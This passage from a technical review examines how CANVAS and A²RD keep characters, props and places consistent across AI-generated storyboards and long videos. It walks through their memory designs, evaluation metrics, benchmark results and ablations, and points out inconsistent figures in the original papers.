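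An average can hide a serious error. A candidate with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4.0 and beats one with 4, 4, 4 and 3, which averages 3.75, even if the 1 means a stolen object is still on display. CANVAS also has no minimum score, so if all the candidates are poor, it keeps the least bad one. Co-Director's keyframe loop would instead rewrite the prompt and try again.

A vision-language model then extracts new anchors from the chosen picture and stores each one under its name and planned state. The main text of *CANVAS* describes replacing a location's picture only when an object's change alters the scene, but the algorithm in the appendix replaces it after every shot. Replacing it every time is riskier because small errors in the location could build up from copy to copy, as they do when each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one.

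CANVAS always adds the winning picture to its memory, so only the selection step can keep out a mistake such as the cut cake in the film about Ines. ATAS, by Wang and colleagues, first judges whether a clip is good enough for the film, then whether it is reliable enough for the memory, so a flawed clip can stay in the film without affecting later ones. *StoryEngine* (Wang, Wang and Jin, 2026) lets the last frame of a clip guide the next clip only as far as the frame agrees with the planned state. If the cake should be whole and the frame shows it cut, the system excludes the cake or discards the frame.

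### The museum story, shot by shot

The main example in *CANVAS* follows two characters, Ethan and Lena, through five shots in a museum. Ethan wears a trench coat throughout, while Lena changes from a blue dress into a security jacket and back. Someone also steals a golden artifact from its display case.

| Shot | Event | Planned state | Retrieved | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ethan and Lena examine the artifact in the gallery | Blue dress; artifact present | Character pictures only | The gallery with the artifact; Ethan in his coat; Lena in the dress |
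| 2 | The gallery scene continues | Blue dress; artifact present | Frame 1 and the character pictures | Frame 2 and new pictures of what it shows |
| 3 | Lena puts on a jacket in the security room | Jacket; artifact present, out of view | Character pictures only | The security room; Lena in the jacket |
| 4 | Lena returns to the gallery and the artifact is gone | Jacket; artifact stolen | The stored gallery; Lena in the jacket | The gallery with an empty case |
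| 5 | Lena is in the gallery in her dress again | Blue dress; artifact absent | The gallery with the empty case; Lena in the dress | Frame 5 and new pictures of what it shows |

No earlier frame contains everything required for shot 5. Frames 1 and 2 show the right dress, but the artifact is still in its case. Frame 4 shows the empty case, but Lena is wearing the jacket. CANVAS stores characters and places separately and labels each with its state, so it can combine the dress from frame 1 or 2 with the gallery from frame 4.

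Shot 4 is the riskiest for the memory. The stored gallery picture still contains the artifact, so the image model receives a reference that contradicts the plan and has to leave the object out. If the model fails and the selection step misses the error, the updated gallery picture will still contain the artifact, which will carry over into shot 5. In shot 3, Lena's appearance has just changed, so the retrieval rule requires a canonical picture of her in the jacket, but *CANVAS* doesn't explain when the system draws one.

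Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of costume change in *EvoState*. In 30 of their 50 stories, a character switches to a second outfit and later returns to the first. EvoState, like CANVAS, stores pictures by character and appearance. When the researchers replaced those entries with whole past frames and left the rest of the system alone, the score for correct outfits fell from 0.93 to 0.84, while the score for recognizable identity barely changed (0.99 to 0.98). Past frames were enough to keep the character recognizable, but were less reliable for choosing the right outfit. This is good evidence for CANVAS's way of organizing its memory, although it comes from another system.

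### How ContinuityEval scores a storyboard

The CANVAS researchers created ContinuityEval, a measure in which a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, scores pairs of frames from 1 to 5. Comparing frames in pairs means the measure can detect the kind of drift seen in a short drama from *DramaChain Bench* (2026), where a weak model changed the lead characters between the fifth and seventh shots.

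For characters, the judge compares each appearance with the next and gives separate scores for the face, the clothes, and the hair and body. ContinuityEval skips a pair if the story requires a change of appearance. If a character appears in k frames, its score is the average over the k − 1 transitions, and the storyboard's score is the average over all characters.

For backgrounds, the judge lists fixed parts of the building, such as walls, doors and windows, in both frames. It counts a violation whenever a part appears, vanishes or moves in a way that camera movement can't explain:

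background consistency = 100 × (1 − violations / max(N_A, N_B))

N_A and N_B are the numbers of parts visible in the two frames. A result of 90 or more scores 5, 75 to 89 scores 4, 55 to 74 scores 3, 30 to 54 scores 2, and anything lower scores 1. If one part out of eight has moved, the result is 87.5 and the score is 4.

The score for props, meaning movable objects, depends on how many look identical in both frames:

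prop consistency = 100 × matching props / min(N_A, N_B)

Both methods measure resemblance, which is sometimes different from correctness. In the museum story, Lena changes clothes between shots 2 and 3 and again between shots 4 and 5, so ContinuityEval skips both pairs. It never compares the dress in shot 5 with the one in shot 2, so the score would not drop if shot 5 showed a completely different blue dress. The prop formula can also miss an error. Suppose a frame from before the theft shows a case, a sign and the artifact. A correct frame from after the theft shows only the case and the sign, so two of two props match and the score is 100. If the image model wrongly includes the artifact, three of three match and the score is still 100.

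### Results on three benchmarks

ViStoryBench-Lite has 20 stories and ST-Bench has 30. The researchers considered both too easy for testing long-range continuity, so they had GPT-5.2 write a third set, HardContinuityBench. Its locations reappear after an average gap of 5.6 shots, compared with 2.3 in ST-Bench and 1.4 in ViStoryBench-Lite. Objects change state 3.6 times per story, compared with 1.2 and 0.8. HardContinuityBench has only five stories, so it contains about 18 object changes in total.

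Gemini-CT, the strongest of the four baselines, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image the previous frame and a character picture for each shot. CANVAS uses the same image model, so comparing the two comes close to a direct test of whether keeping a world state works better than conditioning on the previous frame. The percentages below are recalculated from the scores.

| Benchmark | Background, consecutive shots | Background, revisited places | Props | Characters |
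|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViStoryBench-Lite | 4.52 → 4.83 (+6.9%) | 4.00 → 4.83 (+20.8%) | 4.56 → 4.88 (+7.0%) | 4.05 → 4.30 (+6.2%) |
| ST-Bench | 4.62 → 4.94 (+6.9%) | 3.99 → 4.73 (+18.5%) | 4.41 → 4.73 (+7.3%) | 3.98 → 4.24 (+6.5%) |
| HardContinuityBench | 4.48 → 4.88 (+8.9%) | 3.83 → 4.88 (+27.4%) | 4.06 → 4.19 (+3.2%) | 4.39 → 4.91 (+11.8%) |

CANVAS gains most when the story returns to an earlier place. This is expected, because Gemini-CT can copy the room only from the previous frame, which no longer shows it. Among the character scores, clothing improves most on all three benchmarks, by 15.0 percent on HardContinuityBench compared with 6.9 percent for faces. This also fits the design, because the plan tracks outfits.

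The gain for props is smallest on HardContinuityBench, where objects change most often. CANVAS may handle these changes less well than the museum example suggests. The small gain may also come from how props are scored, since a display case that breaks as the story requires would lower the score.

Some of the percentages in *CANVAS* are inconsistent. The abstract reports improvements of 21.6 percent for backgrounds, 9.6 percent for characters and 7.6 percent for props. For revisited places, the discussion of the results reports gains of 14.0 percent on HardContinuityBench and about 12 percent on the other two benchmarks, but the scores in the table work out to 27.4 percent on HardContinuityBench and 20.8 and 18.5 percent on the others. The other gains in that discussion match the table. The 14.0 percent figure would be right if Gemini-CT had scored 4.28 instead of 3.83.

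The abstract's figures come closest to a separate test in the appendix, which uses GPT-5 as the judge so that a Google model isn't grading Google's images. In that test, CANVAS improves revisited backgrounds by 21.1 percent (3.80 to 4.60), characters by 9.4 percent (3.82 to 4.18) and props by 7.6 percent (4.20 to 4.52). Only the figure for props matches the abstract exactly, and the appendix doesn't name the dataset. Averaging the gains across the three main benchmarks gives 22.2, 8.2 and 5.8 percent, which fits less well. If the abstract refers to the GPT-5 test, its background figure covers only revisited places, and the gain for consecutive shots is 7.0 percent. The 12 and 14 percent figures remain unexplained, but both judges rank CANVAS first on every measure.

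CANVAS's lead is much narrower on ViStoryBench-Lite's own measures. It scores 0.61 for matching the reference characters, against 0.60 for Story-Iter, which redraws a story repeatedly using its own earlier frames. The two tie at 0.71 for keeping characters consistent between images. CANVAS follows the descriptions about as well as Gemini-CT (3.60 against 3.61). Both of CANVAS's character scores are higher than Co-Director's on the same benchmark, though the two teams ran their tests separately.

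### Which parts of the system matter

The researchers removed one component at a time and scored the results with ContinuityEval.

| Component removed | Background, consecutive shots | Background, revisited places | Props | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.24 |
| Canonical character pictures | – | – | – | 2.59 |
| Retrieval of character pictures | – | – | – | 4.05 |
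| Updates to character memory | – | – | – | 4.03 |
| Grouping of shots by location | 2.45 | 3.34 | 4.45 | – |
| Reuse of stored backgrounds | 2.12 | 2.44 | 4.54 | – |
| Planning for future events | 4.76 | 4.11 | 3.55 | – |
| Updates to object states | 4.34 | 4.33 | 3.76 | – |

The largest drops may overstate how much the removed parts contribute. Without canonical pictures, CANVAS scores 2.59 for characters, while the weakest baseline on ST-Bench scores 3.57. Without stored backgrounds, it scores 2.12 for consecutive shots, while the weakest baseline scores 3.22. Removing either part makes CANVAS worse than much simpler systems, which suggests that the rest of the pipeline breaks down without it. Canonical pictures also can't explain CANVAS's lead, because every system in the comparison received them. Retrieving character pictures and updating them during the story each add only about 0.2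 points.

Removing planning for future events lowers the score for props the most, from 4.73 to 3.55. This supports the idea behind the Santa Claus example that a room looks more consistent if its first picture already contains what later shots will need.

*CANVAS* is also inconsistent about which stories these tests used. It reports 20 sampled stories, including some from HardContinuityBench, but the complete system's scores are identical to its ST-Bench scores. If the reduced versions ran on different stories, part of each difference in scores comes from the stories themselves. That could matter for a drop of 0.2 points but hardly for one of more than two.

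A separate experiment removed the step that chooses between candidates. On HardContinuityBench, the score for revisited places hardly changed (4.88 to 4.83), but the character score fell from 4.91 to 4.63, losing more than half of its lead over Gemini-CT. The same was true of the character scores on the other two benchmarks. This suggests that almost all of the improvement in backgrounds comes from the plan and the memory, while much of the improvement in characters comes from generating several pictures and keeping the best. Gemini-CT might close some of the gap in character scores if it also chose between candidates.

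Tests of StoryEngine also suggest that reference pictures contribute more than the written record. When Wang, Wang and Jin removed its tracking of story states, its average score fell from 0.769 to 0.755, compared with 0.712 when they removed its reference pictures and spatial planning. Miao and colleagues found a large benefit from writing down the state, but they deliberately left the answer out of their prompts. A storyboard description may already mention that Lena is in her blue dress, which leaves less for a separate record to add. An explicit state should be most useful when the script doesn't restate what happened earlier.

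### What human annotators preferred

The researchers also ran a preference study with 60 scenes from 20 stories. Annotators compared CANVAS's version of each scene with each of the four baselines' versions, one pair at a time, for a total of 240 pairs. They chose the better version or declared a tie, judging backgrounds, props, characters and overall quality. They were told to check that stolen objects didn't reappear, so this study covers an error that the prop formula can miss.

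CANVAS won up to 90.9 percent of comparisons for backgrounds and props and 86.7 percent overall against AutoStudio, an earlier multi-agent system that draws images over several rounds of instructions. It won 68.3 percent against the strongest baseline. If each pair counts once, that is 41 of 60 scenes, which would be unlikely by chance alone. However, three scenes from the same story are not independent tests.

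All 15 annotators were members of the authors' research group. They saw the storyboards in random order and didn't know which system had made each one, which reduces the risk of bias. But colleagues may recognize a system's typical pictures or share its makers' idea of what matters in a storyboard. Outside raters would make the result more convincing.

### From storyboards to video

To test whether better storyboards lead to better videos, the researchers gave the keyframes from each system to the same generator, Veo 3.1, with identical prompts. They joined the clips into videos of about 90 seconds, far longer than Co-Director's 12-second ads. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the videos from 1 to 5 on eight measures.

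| Source of keyframes | Narrative coherence | Character consistency | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| Gemini-CT | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3.33 |
| Story-Iter | 2.60 | 1.80 | 3.13 |
| AutoStudio | 2.80 | 2.00 | 3.03 |
| Story2Board | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.63 |

The differences in character consistency are much larger in the videos than in the storyboards, so small faults in the keyframes may grow once the generator adds motion. Story2Board, another storyboard method, scored slightly higher than CANVAS for following the script (3.60 against 3.40), and Story-Iter scored higher for obeying physical laws (4.40 against 3.80). A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also ranked CANVAS first for character consistency (4.00 against 2.50 for the next best) but gave it a smaller lead in narrative coherence (3.00 against 2.25).

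These tests were probably very small. Nearly all the first judge's averages are multiples of 0.2, which is what whole-number scores for about five videos would produce, and all the second's are multiples of 0.25, which suggests about four videos. Both judges are Google models, and the published results include no human ratings of the videos.

The researchers acknowledge that drawing and checking several candidates for every shot takes a lot of computation, that HardContinuityBench is small, and that CANVAS doesn't fully model detailed physical interactions or complex motion between shots. In April 2026, the *CANVAS* project page still listed the code as "coming soon", so other groups could not yet repeat the tests with the original software.

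The limit on motion matters most for video. A keyframe fixes only the start of a clip, so the ending depends on what the generator produces. If Lena puts her bag on a bench halfway through a clip, the bag's new position appears in neither the plan nor the memory, so the next keyframe may show it back on her shoulder.

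## Generating a long video segment by segment: A²RD

Unlike CANVAS, A²RD (Agentic Auto-Regressive Diffusion) generates the footage itself, one segment at a time. A vision-language model describes each finished segment, so the next segment can start with Lena's bag on the bench where she left it. Do, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the system on videos of one to ten minutes.

### How errors build up

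A system generates video autoregressively when it makes the segments in order and bases each one on those before it. For a storyline S and segments V₁ to V_N, this splits the probability of the whole video into a product of steps:

p(V₁, …, V_N | S) = ∏ᵢ p(Vᵢ | V₁, …, Vᵢ₋₁, S)

Each step is short enough for an ordinary generator, but flaws carry over from segment to segment, as they do in naive chaining. Suppose each segment copies a character's face from the previous one and adds a small error εᵢ. After i segments, the difference from the original face is

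dᵢ = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εᵢ

If the errors go in random directions, the typical difference grows with √i. After 80 segments, or about ten minutes of eight-second clips, it is about nine times the error of a single segment. If every copy has the same error, such as making the face slightly darker, the difference is 80 times as large. A system that always copies from the original picture has only the latest error, dᵢ = εᵢ. But the original picture can't show that the character has since muddied her coat, so the system also needs recent footage to generate a long story.

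*DynaMem*, another paper on generating video clip by clip, lists semantic drift, fading motion and unstable appearance as the usual symptoms of accumulated error. The initial error can have many sources. *Accelerating Autoregressive Video Diffusion via History-Guided Cache and Residual Correction* reports that errors from even the small approximations developers use to speed up a generator accumulate over a long video.

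"Autoregressive diffusion" usually refers to a model trained to work this way. *AR-Diffusion* (Sun, 2025) presents one such model, and *BAgger* trains a model on its own flawed output to teach it to recover from drift. A²RD calls an existing generator one or more times for each segment and controls its input, without training any model. Do and colleagues argue that models working frame by frame can't correct a finished frame, because it immediately becomes fixed input for the next. A²RD can remake a segment before any later segment depends on it.

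### Setting up the characters and places

A²RD takes a storyline with one description per segment, S₁ to S_N, and any reference pictures the user provides. It can also write the storyline from a short prompt. In the main tests, Gemini 3 Flash did the planning, prompt writing and judging, Nano Banana 2 generated and edited the still images, and Veo 3.1 generated the video segments.

The set-up has three steps:

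1. Gemini reads the whole storyline and lists the main characters, objects and places. For each place, it works out what every later scene will need there, much as CANVAS adds the fireplace to Santa's workshop in advance. It describes characters and objects only briefly, because their condition may change.
2. Gemini builds a dependency graph, which links each reference picture to at most one other picture that it has to match. A character usually depends on a place, and an object on a place or its owner. The graph has no loops, so the system can sort the pictures into an order in which each one comes after the picture it depends on.
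3. Nano Banana draws the pictures in that order, using the earlier ones as references. Groups of pictures with no links between them can run in parallel.

For the film about Ines, the system might draw the bakery first, then Ines, then her cake. The party hall has no link to the bakery, so the system could draw both at the same time.

### What the memory contains

The memory contains these reference pictures, a database of earlier prompt corrections, and a record of each finished segment. The record for segment i has three parts, Mᵢ = {Tᵢ, Fᵢ, Vᵢ}:

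- Tᵢ is a written state. It describes how each character, object and place looks, how it changes and how it moves. It also lists spatial relations (the car is to the left of the garage) and the camera's movements.
- Fᵢ contains the first and last frames, which preserve visual details that words leave out.
- Vᵢ is the complete footage, which the system uses to match motion between segments and to recover frames from the middle of a clip.

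Gemini writes the state in two passes. It describes the first frame, then processes the whole segment and adds whatever appeared or changed later. It gives positions relative to other things in the scene, because "on the left of the picture" stops being true when the camera turns.

The plan in CANVAS lists what the script requires, whereas the written state in A²RD describes what the generator produced. A²RD can therefore keep track of unplanned details, such as the bag on the bench, but it can also record the generator's mistakes as fact.

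### Extrapolation and interpolation

A²RD can generate a segment in two ways. In extrapolation, the generator receives the first frame and a prompt, and the ending is open. In interpolation, it receives the first and last frames and fills in the motion between them. Extrapolation lets the action develop naturally, but anything absent from the first frame may drift. Interpolation controls the ending, but the motion can look forced if the last frame isn't a plausible result of the next few seconds.

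The system extrapolates segment i only if both of these conditions hold:

- Sᵢ doesn't move to a different established place.
- Sᵢ₊₁ continues directly from Sᵢ in place and time.

Otherwise, it interpolates. For the final segment, only the first condition applies. In one story, a ceramist packs some small items in the first scene and is in a cobbled alley in the second. The alley already has a reference picture, so A²RD interpolates towards it. He starts carving in scene 12 and continues in scene 13, so scene 12 uses extrapolation.

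Every segment after the first begins with the last frame of the previous one. When the story changes location, the planned last frame of segment i shows the opening of segment i + 1, so the change happens inside segment i.

Another rule applies when the story interrupts an action and resumes it later. In one example, scene 6 shows a red sports car, a running dog and a steam train in separate shots. Scene 7 follows the train, and scene 12 returns to the car. The last frame of scene 6 shows only the train, so A²RD searches the stored footage for the last frame of the car's shot and starts scene 12 from there.

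Gemini chose the same mode as human experts in more than 85 percent of cases, and its mistakes were mostly interpolating when it should have extrapolated. Do and colleagues consider these mistakes largely harmless because the image model can sometimes draw a suitable last frame anyway. That may be true of occasional mistakes, but their ablations show that always interpolating damages the story.

### Retrieve, synthesize, refine, update

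**Retrieve.** Before generation starts, Gemini uses the storyline to choose the earlier segments most relevant to each new one, with separate lists for characters, objects and places. When A²RD reaches a segment, it fetches the written states and the first and last frames of the chosen segments, along with any relevant reference pictures. If the new segment directly continues an earlier one, A²RD also fetches the earlier segment's footage.

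**Synthesize and refine the boundary frames.** A²RD corrects the first and last frames of a segment, called boundary frames, before it generates any motion, because a bad frame between two segments would spoil both. Nano Banana draws three candidates, and Gemini scores them from 1 to 10 on eight criteria. Four criteria compare the frame's characters and objects, place, story progress, and spatial arrangement with earlier pictures. Two compare its written state with earlier states, and the last two check whether the frame follows the prompt and is physically plausible.

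The spatial criterion is separate because a frame can pass the other checks and still be unusable. In one test, a white car faced opposite directions in two frames. The car looked right otherwise, but the generator would have had to turn it around to connect the frames.

If the average score is below 9, Gemini decides whether to edit the picture or regenerate it. An edit corrects only one fault, because image models often fail to fix several at once. For larger faults, Gemini rewrites the prompt and Nano Banana generates a new picture. The system allows two rounds and keeps the highest-scoring candidate from either round.

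**Synthesize and refine the segment.** Veo then generates three candidate segments, which Gemini scores on consistency within the segment, continuity with the previous footage, and basic quality. If the segment was interpolated, Gemini corrects it by rewriting only the prompt, since both boundary frames have already been refined. If it was extrapolated, A²RD edits out the faults in the last frame of the best attempt, then generates the segment again, holding the first frame and the corrected last frame constant. The earlier attempt determines how the action develops, and the corrected frame keeps the details from drifting.

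In a story about a carpenter, his blue scarf was missing from the last frame of one segment. In the next segment, his face resembled the reference picture but was a different person's. A better prompt might restore the scarf, but words can't specify an exact face, so editing the last frame is more reliable.

The system also keeps a separate memory for prompt rewriting. It labels an earlier rewrite a success if every score improved and a failure if every score fell. It then finds similar cases and has Gemini derive lessons from them. In one example, Gemini derived 12 lessons from 10 successes and 5 failures. One lesson was to replace references to an "established" camera angle with descriptions of visible objects. The new prompt raised the average score from 6.4 to 8.3.

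**Update.** A²RD saves the chosen frames, the footage and the written state, then moves on to the next segment.

Do and colleagues also built a faster version, A²RD-Par. It makes and corrects all the boundary frames first, then generates every segment in parallel without correcting the footage.

### A pot that disappears for ten segments

One test story in *A²RD* concerns a Dutch oven, a heavy cast-iron cooking pot. In scenes 1 to 5, a chef browns beef in it and adds wine. In scenes 6 to 15, he slices carrots, sets the table and wipes the counter while the pot is out of sight. In scene 16, the pot reappears, full of stew.

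Scene 16 doesn't directly continue scene 15 because some time has passed between them, so the mode rule selects interpolation for segment 15. The last frame of segment 15 has to show the opening of scene 16, so A²RD draws the returning pot while it is still making the segment in which the chef wipes the counter.

The table applies the published procedure to this story, with invented details for the pot's appearance.

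| Part of the system | What it does | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Draws the pot and a kitchen containing the stove, sink and counter | The stove moves when the camera returns to it |
| Written state | Records that a black pot with two handles is on the left burner | The prompt says only "Dutch oven", and the pot comes back on another burner |
| Retrieval | Fetches frames and states from scenes 1 to 5 | The latest frames show a counter, so the image model invents a new pot |
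| Mode rule | Gives segment 15 a planned last frame | The video generator decides how the pot looks partway through a clip |
| Frame refinement | Compares the new pot with the old one and redraws it if it is red | Segment 16 starts with the wrong pot |
| Segment refinement | Corrects the lid if it turns to glass when the chef lifts it in scene 17 | The glass lid carries over into scene 18 |
| Update | Saves the dried drips that appear on the pot in scene 19 | The pot is clean again in scene 20 |

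Frame refinement is the hardest step here because Gemini has to allow the change from raw beef to stew, which the story requires, but still reject a different pot. The video-stage check doesn't compare the pot with the old one again, because it uses earlier footage only if the new segment directly continues it, and segment 16 doesn't continue segment 5.

A marathon story in *A²RD* shows how the written states can help. A runner's race number, 402, is out of sight for about nine scenes and should be visible again in scene 38. Without the written states, the new frame left out the number, a rainbow and the tables for a family reunion. With them, all three returned. This is a single example selected by the researchers, but it shows why pictures alone may not be enough, since the image model also needs information about which of their details still matter.

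### LVBench-C

The pot story comes from LVBench-C, a benchmark that Do and colleagues created because existing tests rarely involve long absences. In its stories, main characters, objects or places disappear for at least ten segments and then return, sometimes in a different condition. The stories last 3, 5 or 10 minutes (24, 40 or 80 scenes). One of the ten-minute stories moves between the lantern room, staircase and ground floor of a lighthouse during a storm, and each place is in worse condition every time the story returns to it.

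A Gemini model wrote the stories from the researchers' instructions and example. It then removed near-duplicates and checked the rest for problems such as contradictions, repetition and forced actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them again, so the model that wrote the stories wasn't the only one to approve them. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand.

*A²RD* gives the number of stories as 120 in its text and 125 in a table. The difference comes from the ten-minute set, which has 25 stories by one count, but only 20 when the counts for the three types of change are added up. The table's total of 5,200 scene descriptions matches 125 stories (50 × 24 + 50 × 40 + 25 × 80). The published experiments used only 50 of the stories, of which 20 were three-minute, 20 five-minute and 10 ten-minute.

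### Results from one to five minutes

For the one-minute test, the researchers took 40 prompts from the existing benchmark VBench-Long and split each into eight continuous segments. For longer videos, they used LVBench-C. All the systems used the same underlying models. Three of the six baselines were simple methods, such as starting each segment from the last frame of the previous one. The other three were MovieAgent, ViMax (another multi-agent system) and VideoMemory, which keeps a bank of reference pictures.

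To measure character consistency, a program cuts the characters out of the keyframes and converts each cut-out into a vector, a list of numbers describing its appearance. The score is the average cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), between a character's vectors from scenes in which the character should look the same. The consistency of places is measured in the same way from the backgrounds. Gemini 3 Pro scores the video's narrative coherence from 0 to 1.

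| Length | System | Narrative coherence | Characters | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Naive chaining | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | ViMax | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| | VideoMemory | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| | A²RD-Par | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| | A²RD | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 3 minutes | Naive chaining | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| | ViMax | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | VideoMemory | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
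| | A²RD-Par | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| | A²RD | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 5 minutes | Naive chaining | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| | ViMax | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | VideoMemory | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| | A²RD-Par | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| | A²RD | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The abstract of *A²RD* reports improvements of up to 30 percent in consistency and 20 percent in narrative coherence across videos of one to ten minutes, but both figures come from the one-minute test. The 30 percent is the improvement in character score from VideoMemory's 0.57 to A²RD's 0.74, though it is 28 percent when calculated from the unrounded scores. The 20 percent is the improvement in narrative score over naive chaining.

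The gains over the best baseline are smaller in the longer videos. At three minutes, A²RD leads by 16 percent for characters, 17 percent for places and 5 percent for narrative coherence. At five minutes, it leads by 16, 4 and 15 percent. The best baseline for characters at five minutes is Naive-Par, one of the simple methods, which plans all the last frames in order and then generates the segments in parallel.

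All the systems score much lower for consistency on three-minute videos than on one-minute ones, but length may not be the main reason. The one-minute videos each show one continuous scene, while the longer stories change location and bring things back after long absences. A²RD's consistency scores barely change between three and five minutes, where the type of story stays the same.

A²RD-Par also scores higher than the full system on the consistency of places in both three- and five-minute videos, even though it never corrects the footage. Segment refinement therefore doesn't improve every kind of consistency, at least by this measure.

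Part of A²RD's advantage comes from making several attempts at each segment. Do and colleagues tested this on the one-minute videos by giving the autoregressive baselines as many attempts as A²RD and having Gemini 3 Pro pick the best. This raised VideoMemory's average consistency from 0.65 to 0.71. A²RD scored 0.78, so its lead over VideoMemory fell from about 20 percent to about 10 percent. Without refinement, A²RD scored 0.73, still slightly ahead of VideoMemory with the extra attempts, which suggests that the memory and planning help too.

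The system also improved results from two open video generators on the one-minute test. Compared with naive chaining, it raised the character score from 0.50 to 0.70 with LTX-Video and from 0.51 to 0.69 with Wan 2.2. Wan can't interpolate, so its videos used extrapolation throughout.

### What human raters thought

Seven people rated the one-minute videos from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had made them. A²RD averaged 4.68, followed by A²RD-Par with 4.29, VideoMemory with 3.93 and naive chaining with 3.92. A²RD came first on all six criteria, including characters (4.89) and narrative coherence (4.75). For places, the raters gave it 4.52 and A²RD-Par 4.17, so A²RD-Par's lead for places in the longer videos may not reflect what viewers would notice.

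A²RD's lowest rating was 4.34, for smooth transitions. Do and colleagues compare this with 3.34 for the best baseline, but their table lists naive chaining at 3.63, which reduces the lead from 1.00 to 0.71.

At least two people rated each video. The researchers didn't report how far the raters agreed because they considered agreement between only two people not very informative. Still, the lead of 0.75 over the best baseline is large and consistent with the automatic scores. There are no human ratings for the three-, five- or ten-minute videos, so the human evidence covers only eight segments of one continuous scene.

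### The ten-minute videos

The researchers tested A²RD on ten stories of ten minutes each, more than the one ten-minute film that Le Fil IA reports. The 30 percent gain comes from the one-minute videos. Le Fil IA wrongly applies it to the ten-minute videos, but the researchers ran no other system at that length.

For the ten-minute test, a model judge compared the first frame of each segment with earlier frames and reference pictures, and marked any obvious change that the story didn't explain. The researchers had used the same method on the five-minute videos, where A²RD beat the baselines on all three measures.

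| Segments without an obvious error | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Objects | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Places | 91.8% | 84.0% |

On average, about 13 of the 80 segments in a ten-minute video have an obvious error in the setting, 8 have one in a character and 7 have one in an object. The error rate for characters is almost three times as high as in five-minute videos, and the rate for settings is about twice as high. The five-minute videos use different stories, so length may not explain the whole increase.

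These are probably underestimates. The judge ignores small changes by design, and it examines only first frames, so it misses a shirt that changes colour mid-clip and changes back. The researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand and agreed with 80 percent. The test shows that A²RD can keep most of a ten-minute story recognizable, but not how much better it is than simpler methods at that length or whether people would want to watch the result.

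### Which parts of the system matter

The researchers removed or changed one part at a time and repeated the one-minute test.

| Version | Narrative coherence | Characters | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| No memory | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| No written states | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| No stored footage | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| No refinement of frames or segments | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
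| Simpler prompt rewriting | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| No reference pictures from the set-up | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Always extrapolates | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Always interpolates | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Removing the memory has the largest effect on characters, lowering the character score from 0.74 to 0.51. It also disables refinement, which needs earlier material for its comparisons. But removing refinement alone lowers the score only to 0.68, so most of the drop probably comes from losing the memory itself.

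Written states matter more than stored footage on all three measures. In Do and colleagues' tests, removing the set-up pictures lowers narrative coherence by 0.09 and the score for places by 0.04. These results seem to contradict their claim that the pictures have little effect on the narrative and mainly help with places.

These ablations don't test what LVBench-C was designed to measure. A one-minute video has eight segments, so nothing can disappear for ten segments and return. The memory clearly helps within a continuous scene, but the published ablations don't show which parts of it bring back an object like the pot.

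### Separating creation from consistency

Do and colleagues describe A²RD as a system that "decouples creative synthesis from consistency enforcement". This describes the division of labour accurately. Veo generates the footage and Gemini checks it, and the results with LTX-Video and Wan show that the same checks can work with other generators.

The two goals are harder to separate. Always interpolating gives the best consistency scores in the ablations but the worst narrative score, because fixing both ends of every segment limits what can happen in it. In one example, a woman walks down a Japanese street. Without a criterion for story progress, the frames matched each other closely but she hardly moved forward. The researchers also found that an image model may produce physically awkward frames when matching its references. Gemini therefore has to evaluate the story and the physics as well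 as consistency, and its decisions affect what happens in the video.

The division of labour also depends on Gemini catching the generator's mistakes. If Gemini misses one, A²RD saves the faulty frame and footage, and the written state may describe the mistake as part of the story. Later segments then copy the fault, like the cut cake in the film about Ines, and a correct frame would conflict with the memory.

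An error can reach the memory even after Gemini detects it. When two rounds of refinement don't fix the error, A²RD saves the best attempt, whatever its score. A²RD lacks the separate check that ATAS uses to keep unreliable clips out of the memory.

Some checks also rely on text alone. To score how consistent characters, objects and places are within a segment, Gemini compares its own written descriptions and is told not to watch the video. If both descriptions contain "checked shirt", the check misses a change in its shade. The researchers report a similar failure, in which the image model reproduced a character's checked shirt in a slightly different colour, and say that Gemini sometimes misses such small differences.

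The reference pictures from the set-up offer some protection because they don't change during the video. If the returning pot has the wrong handles, a later check can still compare it with the original picture. But if the system misses the drips on the outside in scene 19, that picture can't help, because it shows a clean pot. The memory is least reliable for changes during the story, which are what LVBench-C tests.

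Good results in a one-minute video don't guarantee good results in a ten-minute one because small risks add up, as in the 16-step film about Ines. If Gemini missed an error in 2 percent of segments, independently of the others, the chance of at least one missed error would be 15 percent over eight segments and 80 percent over 80.

Do and colleagues acknowledge that some errors go undetected and remain after refinement. They expect more accurate judges and stronger models with better control over physical layout to solve this. Keeping places consistent remains the hardest part. In one of their failed examples, a wooden table appears in a café when a server brings a customer coffee. In another, a setting resembles the original but has a different layout.

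They also note that A²RD needs component models that follow instructions well, takes more computation than the baselines, and uses scoring criteria whose assumptions about consistency and quality may not suit every style or culture. For example, a director might want a room in a dream sequence to change whenever the camera turns away. Without different criteria, A²RD might correct this as an error.

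## Correcting a clip by asking questions about it: VQQA

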